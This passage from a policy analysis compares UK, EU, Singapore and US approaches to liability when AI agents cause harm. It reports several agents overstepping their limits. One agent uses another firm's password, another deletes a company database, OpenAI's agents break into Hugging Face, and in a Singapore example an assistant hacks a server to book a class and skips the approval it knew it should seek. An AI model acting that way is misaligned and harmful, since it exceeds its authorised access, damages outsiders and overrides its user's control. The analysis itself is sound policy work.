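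If she has not taken over when the period ends, she becomes responsible for the driving. But the car must deal safely with a user who fails to respond, and she keeps her immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to do so. Once she produces enough evidence to raise the issue of such a failure, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This does much to keep the user out of a moral crumple zone. However, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, and she will presumably need the car's own records to do so.

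These protections are not yet in effect, because the government cannot authorise any self-driving car until Parliament approves the safety principles. techUK expects the remaining consultation around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* reports that the government aims to have the full framework in place in 2027.

### Whether the scheme could work for AI agents

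An agent with a narrow job could probably go through something similar. The vendor of the wholesaler's bookkeeping agent might seek authorisation only for matching payments to invoices in named accounting programs, with read-only access to a mailbox. Examiners could test the agent on past nights' work and plant obstacles such as missing invoices. If the agent passed and then used a stray password, the vendor would answer to the supplier. But if the wholesaler had given the agent extra tools, she would lose her protection, like a driver who tampers with her car.

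The handover might even be easier than in a car. A car on a motorway has to keep driving until somebody takes over, but a bookkeeping agent that is blocked can usually stop and wait until someone is available. A regulator could require it to stop and wait.

A general-purpose agent is much harder to authorise, because it has no fixed task. Examiners could test it on a thousand tasks and its owner could ask for a different one the next day. Some of what agents do also has no obvious human standard. A bookkeeper can be judged "careful and competent", but it is hard to say what that would mean for 1,200 agents using a shared message board. The best a regulator could do may be to authorise the agent's surroundings, such as its sandbox, its credentials and the approvals it needs, without testing its abilities. The British nuclear industry treats critical software in a similar way.

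Enforcement would also be harder, because cars use public roads and carry number plates, while anybody can run an agent on a computer at home. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each agent to an identified person or company, and argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. This would give a website a reason to turn anonymous agents away, but it would do less against an agent that breaks in without going through the registration check.

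### What the AI Act asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, puts duties on people who use AI as well as on those who build it. It calls the user a "deployer", which is close to what "operator" means here, except that it leaves out anyone using AI for purely personal purposes. (In the AI Act itself, "operator" covers the whole supply chain, including importers and distributors.)

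Article 26 requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough for OpenAI to find the Medicare breach.

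Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely, and the design must help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. This treats complacency partly as a design problem, which fits the research on automation better than telling people to pay attention. However, a stop button would not have saved PocketOS's database, because nobody could have pressed it in time.

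These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July.

Even then, the duties won't apply to many agents, because the high-risk class depends mainly on a system's purpose. The class covers safety-regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. The list includes software that screens job applicants, such as Workday's, but normally not agents that write code or do bookkeeping, even if they can delete a company's only copy of its data.

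The list makes sense for the harm its drafters mainly had in mind, an unfair or unsafe decision about a person. It is less suited to agents, whose danger depends on what they can access. An agent that can only rank job applicants would be high-risk, while a coding agent with administrator access would not. The wholesaler could also take on the provider's heavier duties, as well as the deployer's, without noticing. This could happen if she asked her bookkeeping agent to shortlist job applicants, because the AI Act treats someone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider.

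### The new Product Liability Directive

A second European law, the new Product Liability Directive, covers what happens after harm occurs. It keeps strict liability, so a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product however the customer gets it, including as a cloud service. The directive also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

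Suppose a student in Berlin installs a coding agent released in 2027, and it erases her folder of photographs. The vendor's terms may exclude liability for lost data, but the Directive does not let a manufacturer exclude its liability by contract. The student would argue that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a court can consider an AI product's ability to keep learning and the effect of updates that the manufacturer controls. If an update had introduced the fault, the manufacturer could not avoid liability by showing that the agent did not have the fault when she installed it.

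She would have little idea why the agent deleted the folder, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. If she showed that her claim was plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests for destructive behaviour. The court would presume that the product was defective if the developer refused, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. If the technology made a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, she might only have to show that they were likely. The developer could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

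The developer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company in OpenAI's position would struggle to argue this about an agent that overwrites users' files, because OpenAI had measured the problem before release. Finland excludes this defence and will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

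The Directive's biggest limitation is that only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the victim doesn't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data. Eversheds Sutherland says the exclusion for data applies to data used exclusively for work. The Legal 500 describes the covered data more narrowly, as data "not used professionally". This is closer to the Directive's text, so a folder that the student also used for paid work would probably not be covered.

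Most of the victims in the earlier cases would get nothing, even if the same things had happened in Europe after the new law took effect.

| Loss | Claim under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Personal photographs erased by a coding agent | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| PocketOS's production database | No, because PocketOS is a company |
| Errors in the wholesaler's accounts | No, because she uses the data for work |
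| The supplier's bill for investigating the login | No, because the supplier is a company |
| The false post about Scott Shambaugh | At most for a medically recognised psychological injury |

The Directive also does not make the operator liable for running an agent carelessly. A victim who wants to sue the operator has to use national law, usually negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are now arguing about whether to bring AI liability rules back. A Green member dismissed the worry about innovation, arguing that a dangerous product, such as a phone charger that explodes, is not innovative.

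Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many will probably miss the deadline. When Reed Smith surveyed all 27 in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to adoption. Germany has since finished, publishing its law on 27 October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft in early December, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

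A victim in a country that is late to implement the Directive would have to rely on the old national law, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. The courts should interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

Laws will also differ among the countries that meet the deadline. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers. This could be very useful in cases involving agents. If the student sued the vendor of her coding agent, the court could also ask the developer of the underlying model for evidence, though the developer could refuse to reveal trade secrets. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions, and Reed Smith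 notes that courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

Britain may follow. In October, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI as products under the UK's strict liability rules. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, after which the government would have to decide whether to legislate.

### Singapore's guidance for agents

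Singapore has begun with guidance for companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for organisations that build or buy agents. It separates an agent's "action-space", the systems it can reach and change, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. An agent that can use a browser has a large action-space however strict its instructions are, because it can do almost anything a person can do with one. This distinction is closer to the real source of danger than the AI Act's list of purposes.

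IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first and strictest, a person approves every action. At the second, a person approves significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, a person approves only critical steps, such as deleting a database or making an unusually large payment. At the fourth, the agent works without approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards. IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent impractical at scale, so it recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

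It also recommends checking the people who give approvals, for example by monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. Somebody who approves every request within a second is probably not reading them. But the number of overrides is hard to interpret by itself, for the same reason that the interruption rates of Claude Code's users are.

Under the framework, organisations should allocate responsibilities clearly among themselves and their suppliers, but it does not specify who must compensate an injured outsider. When Singapore launched it in January, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said it was "too early" to determine how liability for an agent's errors should work, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*.

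### The agent that broke into a server to book a class

In May, IMDA published a discussion paper on that question, based on the work of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* explains that the paper leaves out criminal and data protection law and makes no specific policy recommendations.

*Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times column by the deputy chief executive of Singapore's government technology agency, describes an example that closely resembles the wholesaler's case. A woman tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The agent needs her data, but the server that holds it is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the server, gets the data and leaks other people's personal information in the process. Its reasoning shows that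 it recognised this as a serious step and would normally have asked her first, but it goes ahead because she is asleep and the class might fill up.

The people whose information leaked could sue for negligence, but the column argues that every element of the claim would be hard to prove. The model's developer has never heard of the company whose server the agent attacked and does not know that this assistant exists, so a court may hesitate to find a duty of care. The woman's instruction, the assistant's safety rules or the model's training could have caused the leak, and the victims cannot see the records that might show which did.

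Foreseeability is also doubtful. The column's question of who could have expected a class booking to turn into a cyberattack was fair when IMDA published the paper in May. It has been harder to ask since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues argue that, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, operators ought to know that this kind of harm is possible, so an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. This seems right for a company that sells agents, but it would be harsh to expect a woman booking a class to have read about those incidents.

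The agent's reasoning suggests that the company that built the assistant shares responsibility. That reasoning included the requirement to ask the user but treated it as optional. A rule that an agent can set aside when its user is asleep gives no protection at night, when people are most likely to leave an agent alone. The company could have enforced the rule outside the model, with a program that blocked any attempt to get past a server's access controls. It could also have made the assistant wait, since the user would almost certainly have preferred missing a class to a break-in.

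The agent's reasoning is weaker evidence against the model's developer, unless the developer's own tests had shown similar behaviour. The woman gave a harmless instruction and would deserve much of the blame only if she had switched off a safeguard or ignored an earlier warning.

A scheme like Britain's would reach this answer faster. If a regulator had authorised the assistant to book classes through named websites, the break-in would fall outside its limits. The authorised company would answer for it unless the woman had tampered with those limits, and nobody would have to work out which part of the system had caused the decision. The EU's new Directive would probably not help the victims, because a leak does not destroy or corrupt their data.

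The column objects that strict liability would remove the incentive to test, because a careful company would be as liable as a careless one. But a company whose tests prevent break-ins pays for fewer of them.

### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The US federal government has asked AI companies to make promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

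An outside auditor could be valuable, since the public still depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face break-in. But the accord is voluntary and, unlike a carmaker in Britain, a company that breaks it loses no authorisation. If a company falsely told customers that it was following the accord, a state attorney general could still treat this as deception, much as Florida and California have done with OpenAI's earlier statements about safety. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it may also encourage them to make vague ones.

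*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft of binding rules that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released on 29 June. The draft covers "custodial user agents", programs that act for a person on a large online platform. The person would have to expressly authorise the agent in a way that is "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". Platforms with at least 50 million American customers would have to admit these agents on fair terms, so Amazon could not simply shut out a shopping agent that met the conditions.

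In return, the agent's provider would have to register it with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and make them available to the user. It could not act against her directions or reasonable expectations, or pass its authority to another agent without her express permission. Independent bodies could certify that an agent meets these duties, and a certified provider would have a presumption in its favour in any action against it.

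This resembles Britain's approach, which also grants protection in return for proof, except that the protection goes to the company instead of the user. Much would depend on how good the certification was. Goodman warns that it is technically very hard to keep an agent faithful to its user and to verify that it has not strayed. To overcome the presumption, a user would also need the provider's records.

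Written limits would still have helped in the earlier cases. If the wholesaler's agent had carried a document that allowed it to use only her own logins, it would have been clear that "match the payments" did not include borrowing a supplier's password. She could also have withdrawn its authority the next morning. But the draft is mainly meant to protect users from their own agents and from the platforms. The supplier whose system the agent entered is neither the user nor a large platform, and would still have to seek a remedy elsewhere.
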